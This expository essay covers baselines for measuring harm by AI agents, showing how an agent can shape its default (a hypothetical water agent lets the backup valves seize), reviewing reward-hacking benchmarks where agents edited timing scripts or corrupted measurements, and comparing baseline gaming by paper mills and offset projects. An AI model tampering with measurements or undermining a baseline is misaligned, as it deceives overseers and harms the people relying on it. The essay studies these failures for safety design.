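Li and colleagues accordingly label each state of the computer as harmful or safe and look for people's preferred route to a safe state, rather than asking the agent to restore an earlier state. They collected 1,130 comparisons between pairs of repair plans. People tended to prefer quick fixes aimed at the main problem to thorough ones that would also prevent a repeat. Their priorities varied with the setting. For example, respect for the user's choices mattered more in cases about mental health support, and speed mattered more in cases about traffic routing.

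The researchers then trained a small model on these comparisons and used it to choose among ten plans written by a language model. On 50 repair tasks, the fitted ratings implied that people would prefer the result 67% of the time over that of Claude Sonnet 4.5 working alone. When the researchers gave the model choosing the plans a written list of what people value, instead of training it on their choices, the figure was 61%. Sonnet 4.5 is well behind current models, so the gap may be different now.

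Li and colleagues told the agents that they had done harm, so the agents did not have to work this out themselves. The people judging the plans also often disagreed. On the 130 pairs of plans that two people judged, their agreement was only 0.15, where 0 is what chance would produce and 1 is perfect agreement. Li and colleagues see this as a real difference in values. If they are right, no single baseline would settle how far an agent should go in undoing its mistakes, because the people affected would not agree on where it should stop.

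## How an optimizer can gain by shaping the default

The agents in the grid worlds reduced their penalties by staying close to the baseline or returning to it. Some agents have another option, which is to make the baseline worse. A harm penalty is proportional to

max(0, baseline − actual).

In the insulin pump example, the patient's score is 65 and the protocol's is 75, so the harm is 10. The harm would disappear if the patient's score rose to 75, but also if the protocol's score fell to 65, which would do nothing for the patient. An agent that only minimizes its penalty will choose whichever is easier. Shaping the default means making the baseline worse so that later conduct looks harmless by comparison.

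The penalty can't fall below zero, but with a low baseline, people's well-being can fall a long way before any penalty applies. The agent has a stronger incentive to lower the baseline if the designer also rewards benefit, because every further reduction then increases its reward.

### A test for exploitable baselines

An agent can gain by shaping the default only if its earlier actions influence the baseline. Otherwise, it can reduce the penalty only by leaving people better off.

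Everitt, Carey and colleagues (2021) prove a general version of this in *Agent Incentives*. They draw the agent's situation as a diagram with arrows from causes to effects, including the agent's decision and its utility. The agent can have an incentive to use a variable to increase its utility only if a chain of arrows runs from the decision through that variable to the utility. The penalty depends on the baseline, so the baseline always has an arrow to the utility, and designers only have to check for a chain from the decision to the baseline. *The Reasons that Agents Act* (2024) similarly shows that an agent intentionally causes an outcome only if the outcome lies on such a chain.

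When a chain exists, some set of equations that fits the diagram produces the incentive, but the equations that describe the real system may not. The diagram also doesn't show how strong an incentive is, and designers can draw the diagram incorrectly. The theorem covers a single decision, but that decision can be the choice of a whole policy, so the theorem also applies to an agent that acts many times.

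The table applies the test to each candidate, including the views that try to do without a counterfactual baseline.

| Baseline | Can the agent influence it? | How, or with what exception |
|---|---|---|
| Status quo | No | Unless it can restart the clock or edit the record |
| Inaction (never deployed, or no-ops since the start) | No | But it may influence the model that estimates it |
| Stepwise inaction | Yes | Through the state of the world just before its latest action |
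| Default policy followed from the start | No | Unless someone rewrites the policy or learns it from the agent's conduct |
| Default policy applied from now on | Yes | By spoiling the situation that the policy has to deal with |
| Expected course, forecast at the start | No | Unless it can edit the record |
| Expected course, current forecast | Yes | Through anything the forecast takes into account |
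| Expected course, customary standard | Yes, slowly | By getting people used to less |
| Fixed cutoff for a bad state | No | Unless someone revises the cutoff |
| Alternative picked out by the conversation | Yes | By bringing up worse alternatives |

A current forecast is especially easy to influence because it may include the agent's own future conduct. If forecasters correctly expect an agent to do a bad job, doing one meets expectations and counts as harmless. A customary standard can also fall, but more slowly, much as a patient who has lived with an illness for years may come to regard it as normal.

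The status quo baseline is safe from manipulation only while its measurement date stays fixed. An agent that could trigger a new measurement would gain by doing so when the patient was at their worst, because later outcomes would then look less harmful by comparison.

### The town's water

Suppose an AI agent runs a town's water pumps. The service scores 90 out of 100 when the agent works properly, 80 when operators run the pumps by hand as a backup, and 20 when neither the agent nor the backup is working. The agent can also run the pumps at their lowest setting, which saves electricity but lowers the score to 50.

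The agent earns 40 points for each month it saves electricity by running the pumps at the lowest setting, and its designers subtract twice the harm relative to stepwise inaction. As long as the backup works, service would be 80 if the agent were switched off. The lowest setting therefore causes a harm of 30 and scores 40 − 2 × 30 = −20. Proper operation scores 0, so the agent runs the pumps properly.

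The agent then cancels the contract for maintaining the manual valves, and the valves seize up. It keeps the service at 90 while this happens, so it incurs no penalty. But switching the agent off would now give service of only 20, so the lowest setting counts as a benefit of 30 and scores 40. The agent turns the pumps down to that setting, and the town's service falls from 90 to 50.

| Baseline | Score there after the backup fails | Verdict on the actual 50 |
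|---|---|---|
| Status quo, with operators running the pumps | 80 | Harm of 30 |
| Never deploying the agent | 80 | Harm of 30 |
| Stepwise inaction | 20 | Benefit of 30 |
| Manual operation from the start | 80 | Harm of 30 |
| Manual operation from today | 20 | Benefit of 30 |
| Proper operation by the agent from the start | 90 | Harm of 40 |
| This morning's forecast, which expects the lowest setting | 50 | Neither |

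If the designers had measured harm against never deploying the agent, the lowest setting would score −20 with or without the backup, and the agent would gain nothing by removing it.

The two rows for manual operation describe the same protocol with different branching points. Krakovna and colleagues recommend running any baseline policy from the start because that catches more delayed side effects, and the water case provides another reason to do so. However, a protocol that starts today is vulnerable only to damage it can't work around. A protocol under which the agent runs the pumps properly would still score 90 today, because it doesn't need the backup.

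A backup can also fail without the agent planning it. Towns tend to stop paying for equipment they never use, and operators who never run the pumps forget how. In the insulin pump example, the nurses had moved on to other patients. The stepwise baseline falls in all these cases, so the agent gets credit for a dependence that its presence created.

### Small steps and helpers

The forward simulation described earlier would detect the effect of cancelling the contract. If the agent cancels it and then does nothing, the service settles at 20. If the agent does nothing from the outset, the service settles at 80. The difference is 60, so the agent is penalized 120 points when it cancels. But if the penalty applies only once, the agent regains those points in three months at the lowest setting. To remain a deterrent, the penalty would have to cover the total loss over all the months it is likely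 to continue.

Designers might instead forbid any single action with a large simulated effect, such as lowering the service under the backup by more than 5 points. The agent could still skip one inspection, let one operator's training lapse, and take 18 more steps like these that each lower that service by 3 points. No step would break the limit, but together they would lower the service from 80 to 20. Capping the running total at 15 points would stop the agent at the sixth step. The total would also have to subtract the points that repairs restore, or an agent that ran for years would reach the cap through ordinary wear.

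Splitting the damage into small steps doesn't help against a penalty proportional to the damage, because 20 penalties of 3 points still add up to 60. It would help only if the simulation ignored effects that small.

The stepwise comparison also fails once the agent has set up a helper that acts while the agent does nothing, because the helper's work appears on both sides of the comparison and cancels out. The inaction baseline avoids this problem because an agent that had been idle from the start would not have set up the helper. Naiff and Goel explain that a penalty measuring only the agent's own abilities can also miss what a helper can do.

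### Agents that tamper with the comparison

Some language-model agents interfere with a measurement when that is easier than doing the work. In *Reward Hacking Benchmark*, Thaman (2026) gave 13 models multi-step tasks with shortcuts, such as a readable file containing the answers. The models exploited shortcuts at rates ranging from 0% of runs for Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 13.9% for DeepSeek-R1-Zero. DeepSeek-V3, which shares R1-Zero's architecture and early training but had much less reinforcement learning, exploited them in 0.6% of runs.

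One of Thaman's examples closely matches the formula for shaping the default. An agent has to make a program four times faster. It barely changes the program, but it edits the timing script and adds 50 milliseconds to the baseline. The script then reports a 5.1x speedup, nearly all of it due to the edits. Thaman reconstructed this example from patterns that recurred across runs, so it is not a record of an actual run.

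*InferenceBench* (2026) asks agents to speed up the software that runs a language model, and scores them by the speedup over a baseline. One agent left the baseline alone but corrupted the measurement of its own performance, so its server reported 118 million tokens (pieces of words) per second. The model on that server answered 122 of 500 test questions correctly, just above the 121.6 needed to pass the quality check.

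Neither benchmark gave the agents a harm penalty. The benchmarks show that agents will tamper with a comparison they can easily access, which is only indirect evidence that an agent would let a town's backup fail for the same purpose.

### Defaults learned from people

A developer can also train a model to imitate people, use that model as the default policy, and penalize the agent for departing from it. The agent can then gain without changing the default, by reaching a situation in which the imitation is unreliable, and it may be able to create one. If the water operators' records include no day without a working backup, a model trained on them has to extrapolate to predict what the operators would do on such a day.

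Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024) prove in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* that staying close to an imitator may hardly restrict an agent in new situations. They measure closeness by the KL divergence, which is roughly how much evidence an observer would expect to get from the agent's actions that the agent, rather than the imitator, chose them.

Their proof starts by pairing any ordinary hypothesis about how the operators behave with a switching hypothesis. Under the switching hypothesis, the operators behave in exactly the same way until some event happens for the first time, and from then on do whatever maximizes the agent's reward. No record from before the event can distinguish the two, so a careful imitator favors the ordinary hypothesis only because it is simpler. If the switching hypothesis takes 20 more bits to write down, it keeps at least 2⁻²⁰, or about a millionth,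 of the ordinary one's weight.

The imitator would almost never act on such an unlikely hypothesis, but an agent trained to maximize reward can seek it out. The agent waits for the event and then pursues reward without restraint. Its total divergence from the imitator is at most about 20 bits, however long it continues, so any looser limit fails to stop it, even if the operators would never behave that way.

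More data barely helps, because the extra length depends mainly on how simple the event and the reward are to describe, and simple events keep happening for the first time. Cohen and colleagues prove that the complexity of the simplest event yet to happen for the first time grows more slowly than any computable function that tends to infinity.

They also point out that an agent can diverge greatly from the operators even if both the agent and the operators diverge only slightly from the imitator. Suppose the operators never open a certain valve, but the imitator opens it with a probability of 0.1%. An agent that copies the imitator exactly has zero divergence from the imitator but infinite divergence from the operators.

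These results are about an ideal imitator that no computer could run, so Cohen and colleagues also ran an experiment with Mixtral, an openly available language model. They trained an agent to play a teacher in a chat, with Mixtral playing the student and serving as the default policy. They rewarded the agent for how positive the student's replies sounded. An empty reply from the student counted as neutral and earned 0.5 out of 1, so the agent learned to say nothing, which often led the student to say nothing too.

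The agent did this within a total divergence of 10 or 20 nats per conversation. (A nat is about 1.4 bits.) Ten nats correspond to odds of about 1 in 22,000, and Cohen and colleagues doubt that a teacher keeps answering with silence in even that share of real conversations of this kind. Another language model preferred the original Mixtral's teaching to the trained agent's 85% of the time at 10 nats and 89% at 20.

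The experiment supports one step of the argument, that an optimizer can push an imitator into a simple pattern while giving up little. It doesn't test whether the highest-reward behavior is usually simple, which must also be true for the theorem to matter in practice.

Cohen and colleagues propose a more pessimistic imitator. It assigns each action the lowest probability that any of its plausible hypotheses assigns, and asks a person for help with the remaining probability. If one of those hypotheses correctly describes the operators, an agent that stays within a given distance of this imitator is also within that distance of the operators. In the water case, the agent would probably call an operator when the backup failed. The proof is sound, but in 2024 nobody had a practical way to build such an imitator.

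### Safe baselines go stale

Most of the baselines that the agent can't influence are fixed at the start, so they become less useful over time. After ten years, nobody knows what the water service would be like if the town had never deployed the agent. The town might have built a new plant, or its operators might have retired without replacements. Suppose reasonable estimates of the service without the agent range from 60 to 95. If the actual service is at 75, the agent's effect could be anything from a benefit of 15 to a harm of 20.

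An old baseline can also lead the agent to cause harm. Naiff and Goel warn that reversing a change made long ago may cause severe harm, because people have made decisions that depend on it. If a hospital opened in the town because the agent had raised the water pressure, the agent should not lower the pressure just to match how the town would have been without its action.

Naiff and Goel consider a compromise that limits how far back the comparison goes. The agent would then have a reason to undo recent side effects, such as a door left open, but not old ones. In the water case, though, a one-year limit only delays the problem. The agent can let the backup fail, keep the service at 90 for a year, and then turn down the pumps without ever being penalized, because by then the baseline starts from a town without a backup. A longer limit makes this plan slower and less attractive but also makes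 the counterfactual harder to estimate.

Using current practice as the baseline keeps it up to date, but it also made the doctor's reasoning circular in the tuberculosis example. Some regulated firms have moved their own baselines in a similar way.

### Putting the baseline out of reach

If the designers write down the baseline in advance and the agent can't edit the record, the theorem by Everitt and colleagues rules out any incentive to lower it. But a baseline that stays sensible is hard to write. Lindner and colleagues suggest that experts could design a safe default policy for tasks where doing nothing is dangerous, but warn that this takes a lot of time and isn't always feasible.

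Under the test, the baseline can depend on anything the agent can't influence. The town could decide in advance to set it at 80 in a normal year and 60 in a drought, based on rainfall. This makes the baseline less stale, but only for changes that somebody foresaw.

A third party could deal with the unforeseen changes by estimating what the service would be without the agent, perhaps from similar towns where operators still run the pumps by hand. This works best if the agent doesn't influence those towns or the data. For example, if the agent schedules the yearly test of the backup, it can pick a day when the reservoir is low. Naiff and Goel assume in a footnote that the agent doesn't tamper with its own model of the world. Designers would have to ensure this, especially if the agent makes the estimate itself.

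Thaman's results give some support to keeping the evaluation separate from the agent. Running the grader outside the agent's workspace and protecting its files cut the exploit rate from 6.5% to 3.8%. Three further measures, including removing files the agent didn't need, cut it to 0.8% without reducing task success. These measures protected a grader, so it is still debatable how well they would protect a baseline.

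### Using several baselines at once

Designers can also measure harm against several baselines and penalize the agent for the largest result. After the backup fails, the water agent's status quo and never-deployed baselines are still at 80, and only the stepwise baseline has fallen to 20. The largest harm is still 30, so the agent gains nothing from the failure. This holds as long as at least one of the highest baselines is beyond the agent's influence.

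Averaging gives weaker protection. With the backup working, the lowest setting causes a harm of 30 on all three baselines. With the backup gone, the harms are 30, 30 and 0, so the average falls to 20 and the lowest setting's score rises from −20 to 0. That only equals the score for proper operation, but if the electricity savings were worth more than 40 points, the agent would gain by removing the backup. Carroll and colleagues got good results in simulation from a recommender trained on current, natural and initial preferences together, but they did not test whether it would try to influence any of those baselines.

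Penalizing an agent for the largest harm across baselines exposes it to the faults of every baseline. If a drought would have cut the service to 60 under any operator, the status quo baseline is still 80, so the agent is penalized for the drop the drought caused.

It may be better to use the stepwise baseline as a warning instead of including it in the penalty. The gap between the never-deployed and stepwise baselines measures how much the town has come to depend on the agent. In the water case, the gap grows from 0 to 60 when the valves seize up, whether or not the agent intended this. A town that checked the gap every year could repair the backup before the service got worse.

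### Removing the incentive

Designers can't keep an agent from affecting some things, but they may be able to stop it from gaining by changing them. *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* (Farquhar, Carey and Everitt, 2022) does this for "delicate" parts of the world, such as people's political beliefs, which are hard to specify a reward for and easy to damage deliberately. The method scores an action as if the delicate part were what it would have been under a default action, while letting everything else respond to what the agent did.

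The water agent's designers could treat the backup as delicate and score every plan as if the valves still worked as they did on the first day. The stepwise baseline would then be 80 whatever happened to the valves, and the lowest setting would score −20.

Farquhar and colleagues prove that an agent trained this way has no incentive to control the delicate part. The proof requires that the substituted value doesn't depend on the agent's action, even indirectly, so the method still needs a default that the agent can't influence. They suggest simulating a trusted policy, using a rule for how the delicate part normally changes, or freezing that part at a fixed value.

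In their first experiment, an agent has to reach an ice cream before it melts. The long path earns 1 point and the short path earns 10, but someone is blocking the short path, and the agent can push them into a river. An ordinary agent pushes the person in and gets 10 points. An agent trained with the path-specific objective takes the long path. However, when the researchers made 10% of its actions random, a random action sometimes pushed the person in, and the agent then chose the short path.

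Farquhar and colleagues say that people often want this flexibility. In the water case it would be unwelcome, because an agent with no incentive to break the backup could still take advantage if the backup broke by accident. Freezing the substituted value at its first-day level prevents this, but makes the baseline go stale again.

Their second experiment used a simulated recommender whose users grew more interested in whatever they saw. When the users' preferences were treated as delicate, they drifted more slowly, and the recommendations were about as accurate as before. Some drift remained, and even random recommendations caused some. Removing an incentive therefore makes an agent safe only if the delicate part comes to no harm when the agent isn't trying to influence it. Valves that seize up without maintenance don't meet this condition, and an agent that gains nothing from breaking them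 may also gain nothing from maintaining them.

The method also needs a good causal model. Experiments can't determine the path-specific effects, except those that take a single step, so designers have to rely on a simulator or on further assumptions.

Armstrong and Gorman (2021), in *Counterfactual control incentives*, argue that an agent designed not to manipulate people can still do so because of correlations in its data. In their example, an agent in a mobile game matches a new player with a stronger opponent who has an expensive mace, so that the player will overrate the mace and buy one. To prevent this, the designers make the agent predict purchases as if the player's opinion of the weapons had not changed. But watching the opponent also teaches the player how to use a mace. In the agent's data, this knowledge and the inflated opinion always occur together, so the agent never observes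 what a player with only the knowledge would buy. A model that attributes the purchases to knowledge fits the data, and an agent that uses it will keep choosing opponents with maces.

The researchers whose method Armstrong and Gorman criticized agreed that an agent can influence something as a side effect without having an incentive to control it. They had already changed their term to "instrumental control incentive" to make this distinction clearer. Armstrong and Gorman thought the problem was more dangerous than a side effect, because the agent can learn to behave just as if it were manipulating the player on purpose. The water agent could have the same problem if the backups in its training data had failed only during power cuts. It could not learn whether the missing backup or the missing power caused the bad service on those days.

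## What happened where rules used a movable baseline

In 2007, two paper mills in Maine did much the same thing as the fictional water agent. Both had joined a program in which ISO New England, the region's power grid operator, paid large customers to use less electricity during peak demand. Nobody can meter electricity that a customer didn't use, so ISO New England estimated each reduction by subtracting the customer's actual use from a baseline. The mills could influence that baseline, which is the warning sign in the earlier test for exploitable baselines.

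### Two mills and a five-day baseline

The US Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) investigated both mills. According to FERC's *Order Assessing Civil Penalty* (2013), the baseline began as a customer's average use over its first five business days in the program. ISO New England then updated it daily, but skipped any day when it had accepted the customer's offer to cut back, presumably because use on those days would be unusually low. A customer could therefore keep its initial baseline indefinitely if its offer was accepted every day.

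Lincoln Paper and Tissue normally drew about 16 megawatts (MW) from the grid and generated the rest of its power on site. On the five baseline days, it turned its generator down by 3 MW shortly before measurement began at 7 a.m. and turned it back up after measurement ended at 6 p.m. This raised its draw on the grid to 19 MW and cost it about $10,000. After those five days, it resumed normal generation and its draw returned to 16 MW, which ISO New England paid for as a 3 MW cut. The first day brought in $5,015. Lincoln got about 85%, and the intermediary that had enrolled it kept the rest.

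To keep the baseline frozen, Lincoln offered its cuts at $50 per megawatt-hour, the lowest price allowed, and ISO New England accepted almost every time. Seven offers failed, five of them because Lincoln missed the deadline, and the baseline fell from 19.39 MW to 17.73 MW by February 2008. By then ISO New England had paid about $446,000 for cuts that never happened.

Rumford Paper Company did the same on a larger scale. FERC's *Order Approving Stipulation and Consent Agreement* (2013) describes a mill that usually generated nearly all of its own power. On a consultant's advice, the mill turned its generator down by 30 to 40 MW during the days used to set its baseline, at a cost of $120,000 that it expected to recover within a week. Over the next six months, New England's electricity customers paid it $3.34 million for cuts in demand that never happened.

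Lincoln argued that no rule said how to run a generator during the baseline week. It also argued that the generator was already reducing the mill's demand on the grid, so the baseline should be what the mill would draw with the generator turned down. FERC rejected this alternative counterfactual because the program paid for a change from expected consumption, and Lincoln would have run the generator with or without the payments. FERC also held that conduct can be fraudulent even if no rule specifically forbids it.

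In February 2008, before FERC had punished anyone, ISO New England fixed the program by raising the minimum offer from $50 to $121, so that offers would be accepted less often and baselines would update. Lincoln never had another offer accepted. FERC later ordered Lincoln to pay a $5 million penalty and agreed on a $10 million penalty with Rumford, but both companies had filed for bankruptcy by the time they settled. Rumford paid about $3.04 million, of which $200,000 went toward the penalty. When Lincoln settled, in FERC's *Order Approving Stipulation and Consent Agreement* (2016), nobody knew how much of Lincoln's debt FERC would collect. Both companies accepted the facts without admitting or denying fraud.

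### Waste worth more than the product

HFC-23 is a potent greenhouse gas and a waste product of making the refrigerant HCFC-22. Under the Kyoto Protocol's Clean Development Mechanism, a factory in a developing country could earn credits for destroying the gas, and industrialized countries could use those credits toward their climate targets. The baseline was what the factory would have emitted without the destruction equipment. Within the limits of the crediting rules, a factory could therefore raise its baseline by producing more HFC-23, then earn more credits by destroying the extra gas.

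The profit margin made this very tempting. According to Carbon Pulse's *HFC-23 CDM projects may not be that bad after all, study suggests*, destroying the gas cost less than €1 per tonne of carbon dioxide equivalent, while credit prices peaked at over €24 in 2008. Nineteen projects earned more than 540 million credits, about a third of all credits the mechanism issued.

In *Perverse incentives under the CDM*, Schneider (2011) compared periods when factories could claim credits with periods when they couldn't. The factories produced significantly less HFC-23 when they couldn't earn credits, and the amount of refrigerant they made seemed to depend mainly on the crediting rules. Carbon Market Watch (2011), a campaign group, reports that a United Nations panel confirmed major loopholes in the crediting method and that the board of the Clean Development Mechanism (CDM) suspended the method in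 2010.

Schneider proposed a strict benchmark for the waste counted in the baseline. Suppose the benchmark is 10 tonnes of HFC-23 for every 1,000 tonnes of refrigerant. A factory that makes 1,000 tonnes of refrigerant and 30 tonnes of waste gets credit for destroying only 10 tonnes, even if it destroys all 30. This removes the reward for running the process badly. The factory could still raise its baseline by making more refrigerant than anyone wants, so the rules also need a limit on output.

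The rule gave each factory a reason to make more waste, but the total damage is less certain. A later study, which Carbon Pulse reported on, found that some factories had increased production during the years that set their baselines, while others received too few credits. The two effects may have roughly cancelled out. That matters for the climate, but it is a weak defense of the rule because the incentive was still there.

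Three Russian projects under Joint Implementation (JI), another Kyoto scheme, went further. Carbon Pulse's *Three-quarters of JI offsets unlikely to have led to GHG cuts* reports that in 2011 the projects removed safeguards from their project documents and then increased production of waste gas to unprecedented levels. Physics Today's *Loophole exploited in carbon-credit facilities* (2015) reports that at least two of the plants did so without a matching rise in output of the main product. This is the exception noted earlier, in which someone edits the record of a baseline fixed in advance.

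Anja Kollmuss, one of the researchers who reported the Russian findings, says in The Daily Star's *Carbon credits like 'printing money'* that they could not prove fraud and could only point to the facts. The timing makes an innocent explanation hard to believe, but the researchers had nothing like the sworn testimony that FERC collected from the mill's managers.

### Forests that were safer than forecast

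Forest credits use an expected-course baseline. The developer of a conservation project forecasts how much forest would disappear without it, and earns credits for the difference between the forecast and what actually disappears. If the forecast is too high, the developer can earn credits for protecting trees that nobody was going to cut down.

In *Action needed to make carbon offsets from tropical forest conservation work*, West, Wunder and colleagues (2023) checked such forecasts for projects in six countries. For each site they built a "synthetic control", a weighted mix of unprotected areas whose earlier deforestation matched the site's. They then observed how much forest those areas lost while the project was running. This method accounts for changes that a forecast made at the start could not include, such as a new road or a fall in crop prices.

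Eighteen projects had published enough information to compare credits. Their forecasts implied up to 89 million credits by 2020, but the synthetic controls supported only 5.5 million, or about 6%. Buyers had already used 14.6 million credits to offset their own emissions, almost three times what the projects had achieved.

*Learning lessons from over-crediting to ensure additionality in forest carbon credits* (Swinfield, Williams and colleagues, 2026) combined six independent evaluations of 44 projects. Of these projects, 36 seem to have reduced deforestation, though for most of the 36 the reduction was not statistically significant. Overall, the projects claimed 10.7 times as much avoided deforestation as the evidence supports (95% confidence interval 5.4 to 26.5). The average project claimed about four times too much. The overall figure is higher because nine projects that issued a lot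 of credits were responsible for much of the excess, according to the University of Cambridge's *Carbon credits have enabled vital protection of tropical forests*.

Some people in the industry blamed the evaluators' global satellite maps, which they said miss deforestation that the projects' own maps detect. When Swinfield and colleagues tested this inside the project areas, the global map showed more deforestation, with a median loss of 0.26% a year compared with 0.17% on the projects' maps.

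A better explanation is that developers based their forecasts on unsuitable reference areas. One project in Peru used a reference area right next to it, but that area was 78% forested, compared with 95% for the project. It was also easier for loggers and farmers to clear, because people could reach it in about 14 hours on average, compared with more than 25 for the project. Across the 17 projects that published maps, the reference areas were significantly easier to reach and less forested than the projects. They also lost more forest than the evaluators' control areas, 0.69% a year compared with 0.41%, though with so few projects that difference could be due to chance. Unrealistic models of future deforestation added to the error.

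### Cheating, choosing and getting it wrong

West and colleagues give three possible reasons for the inflated forecasts: developers may have predicted badly, the rules fixed most baselines for ten years even if conditions changed, and some developers may have inflated their baselines to sell more credits. The deforestation data aren't enough to tell these apart. The mills' conduct, by contrast, made commercial sense only as a way to raise the baseline. Lincoln reduced the output of a generator whose power was cheaper than the grid's, and did so only during the hours used to measure its baseline.

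Baselines can also be biased without anyone lying. Suppose a forest would lose 100 hectares without a project and loses 90 with it. Three respectable methods forecast losses of 80, 100 and 120 hectares, so they are right on average. A developer who chooses the third method can defend every step and still claim to have saved 30 hectares, three times the true figure. One who has to use the first method earns nothing and probably drops out. Developers of the early forest projects could choose among several approved methods, each of which left room for judgment about the reference area.

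Choosing the land can have the same effect as choosing the method. In California's forest program, the baseline depends on the average carbon in forests across a large region. *Systematic over-crediting in California's forest carbon offsets program* estimates that about 29% of the credits it analyzed were unjustified, because the averages poorly matched the forests in the program. Landowners can do little to change a regional average, but they can choose which land to enroll, and land that naturally holds more carbon than the average earns credits for trees that were already there.

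A court needs to know which of these happened, because honest mistakes aren't fraud. Someone designing a baseline also needs to know, because the remedies differ. Giving the forecast to an independent body removes the developer's chance to inflate it, but the independent body may still forecast badly. Swinfield and colleagues therefore want independent assessment and fewer choices of method, but say these are not enough without a later check against what happened in comparable forests.

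West and colleagues warn that someone could manipulate even that check by damaging the control areas to make a project look good, and that a long-running project may outlast its controls. They suggest that governments could set baselines for whole regions instead. A developer would find it much harder to influence deforestation across a region than on a few plots.

### What carries over to AI agents

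The mills could inflate their baselines because ISO New England measured them after the mills knew the rules. A few days of unusual behavior could then pay off for months. If ISO New England had used meter readings from the year before anyone had heard of the program, turning down a generator in July would not have changed the baseline. Someone deploying an AI agent can similarly record the status quo before the agent has any control over it.

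The forest projects are a warning about agents that choose among baselines, even if they don't change any of them. If a hospital lets its agent pick from several approved models of how patients would do without the agent, it will tend to pick the one that makes its results look best. Training that rewards a good score is enough to cause this, even if the agent doesn't understand that the choice is misleading.

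The paper mills earned more for every extra megawatt in the baseline, so they most closely resemble an AI agent that is rewarded for benefit, not one that is only penalized for harm.

FERC had the legal power to punish a trick that nobody had thought to forbid, and Rumford's senior managers were worried enough to ask their consultant repeatedly whether the plan was legitimate. Designers of AI agents can't rely on penalties in the same way, because a fine affects an agent's behavior only if its training makes the fine matter. But while FERC could not rerun the summer of 2007, designers can run the same agent a thousand times in simulation, with and without a chance to move its baseline, and compare its behavior.

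These cases are also famous because something went wrong, so we can't use them to estimate how often movable baselines fail. The forest evidence is better for this, since the 44 projects were nearly half of those producing credits by 2020. But it covers only forecasts of deforestation, and an insulin pump may well be easier to predict.

### Marginal risk

AI companies face a similar choice of baseline when they decide whether a new model is safe to release. In *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024) argue that the relevant quantity is marginal risk, the danger a model adds beyond what people can already use. They apply this measure to open models, whose weights (the numbers that determine a model's behavior) anyone can download. A model's explanation of a dangerous virus adds little risk by itself if the same information is already in an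 encyclopedia.

Under Kapoor and colleagues' method, an analyst first names a specific threat and who might carry it out. The analyst then assesses how large the risk already is, what defenses exist, what evidence shows that open models make things worse, and how easily people could build new defenses. Finally, the analyst states the assumptions. Kapoor and colleagues applied this method to seven earlier studies of misuse and found six incomplete. They note that this does not make those studies wrong.

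The method does not always favor release. In early 2024, Kapoor and colleagues judged the marginal risk of using open models to find software flaws automatically to be low, because attackers already had good tools and defenders could use the models too. They judged the marginal risk considerable for fake sexual images of real people. Image editors had made such pictures possible for years, but open models made them much easier for people with no skill to produce. Models have improved a lot since, so the judgment about software flaws may no longer hold.

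The marginal risk of releasing a model's weights depends on the reference point, and Kapoor and colleagues allow more than one. Suppose the risk from some kind of attack is 10 points today. It would be 12 if a company offered its model only through its own website, and 13 if it released the weights. The marginal risk of releasing the weights is then 3 points compared with today but only 1 point compared with the restricted release. Both figures are correct, and a company that wants to release the weights will probably prefer to publish the smaller one.

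There is a good case for using marginal risk. Withholding a model does little for safety if people can download an equally capable one for free, and it keeps a useful tool from researchers, small companies and people defending against attacks. Critics also have to say what risk the model adds, rather than list everything bad someone could do with it.

Developers' own rules now use a movable baseline too. The safety organization Concordia AI wrote *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) with Z.AI, a Chinese developer of open models. The framework treats a model's added risk as minimal if the model only repeats what is already cheap and accessible elsewhere. A model that exceeds the best closed models gets the most intensive testing, and one well below them needs only "lighter-touch measures".

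### Ten small steps

The objection is that every release becomes part of the baseline for the next one. Suppose a rule allows each new model to add up to 3 points of risk compared with what is already available. Ten companies release models one after another, and each adds 2 points. Every release passes, but together they add 20 points.

This rule applies the stepwise inaction baseline to a whole industry, with each release as the latest action. If the rule instead compared the total risk with the risk before the first release, the second model would fail, because it would bring the total to 4.

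Unlike the mills, the ten companies don't have to plan anything. Each can follow the rule and truthfully report that its model added only 2 points. A company that releases often can also raise the baseline by itself if it compares each model with its own previous one.

The problem is worse if the models overlap. If the first company's model adds 20 points and nine other companies then release models with the same abilities, withdrawing any one of the ten would make no difference, so each company can say that its model adds nothing. This is another case of preemption, like the two fires that reach the same house. The 20 points show up only in a comparison with a world where none of the companies had released such a model.

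Tse and colleagues warn that small increases in risk across successive releases can compound into a large one even when each "looks acceptable on its own", and they ask developers to review periodically whether the threshold for release should change. Their scheme also has red lines that stop a release no matter how dangerous the available models already are. But they let developers decide when the accumulated risk is too high.

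A fixed total would be firmer. If the limit were 10 points for the whole industry, five of the ten companies could release their models and the sixth could not, even though its model is no more dangerous than the first company's. Somebody would have to decide which companies could release their models. The limit would also need a starting date, and it would become outdated like any baseline fixed long ago.

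Defenders of marginal risk can reply that the baseline also falls. If software companies use each new model to fix their products, and this removes 2 points of risk before the next release, the total never grows. So the objection depends on whether defenses keep up with releases. They may not, at least for open models, because nobody can recall the weights once people have downloaded them, though better defenses can still reduce the risk those models add.

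### When a competitor goes first

Some companies' safety rules depend partly on what their competitors do. In the April 2025 version of its Preparedness Framework, which sets out how it handles severe risks, OpenAI says it may adjust its safeguards if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable ones. It must first confirm that this has happened. It must also acknowledge the change publicly, judge that the change does not meaningfully add to the overall risk, and keep its safeguards "more protective than the other AI developer". The October 2024 version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy had a similar clause. Anthropic reasoned that it would add little risk in such a case, but it also promised to acknowledge the overall risk and press the US government to act.

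The argument for such clauses is a practical version of the argument for marginal risk. If attackers can already use a rival's unprotected model, strict safeguards on OpenAI's model mostly get in the way of legitimate users, some of whom may move to the rival.

OpenAI's conditions prevent the most obvious kind of race to the bottom, in which two companies keep undercutting each other, but they still allow OpenAI's safeguards to fall as the least careful company lowers its own. Suppose safeguards could be rated out of 10, and OpenAI's are at 8. If a rival releases a comparable model with safeguards at 5, OpenAI could go down to 6. If the rival later drops to 3, OpenAI could go down to 4. OpenAI's safeguards would then be half as strong as they were, despite being stronger than the rival's throughout.

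The condition about overall risk may not stop this, because the rival has already raised the level of risk that OpenAI compares itself with. The public announcement is probably the most useful condition, since governments at least learn from it that the baseline has moved. FERC had to work this out from meter readings and testimony.

### What companies tell their models

The same question arises on a smaller scale whenever somebody asks a language model for information that could be misused. Under Anthropic's constitution, Claude should consider how much difference its help makes when the information is freely available. Free availability can count in favor of answering, but Claude should also weigh other factors, including how likely and how severe the harm is and whether Claude would be its direct cause.

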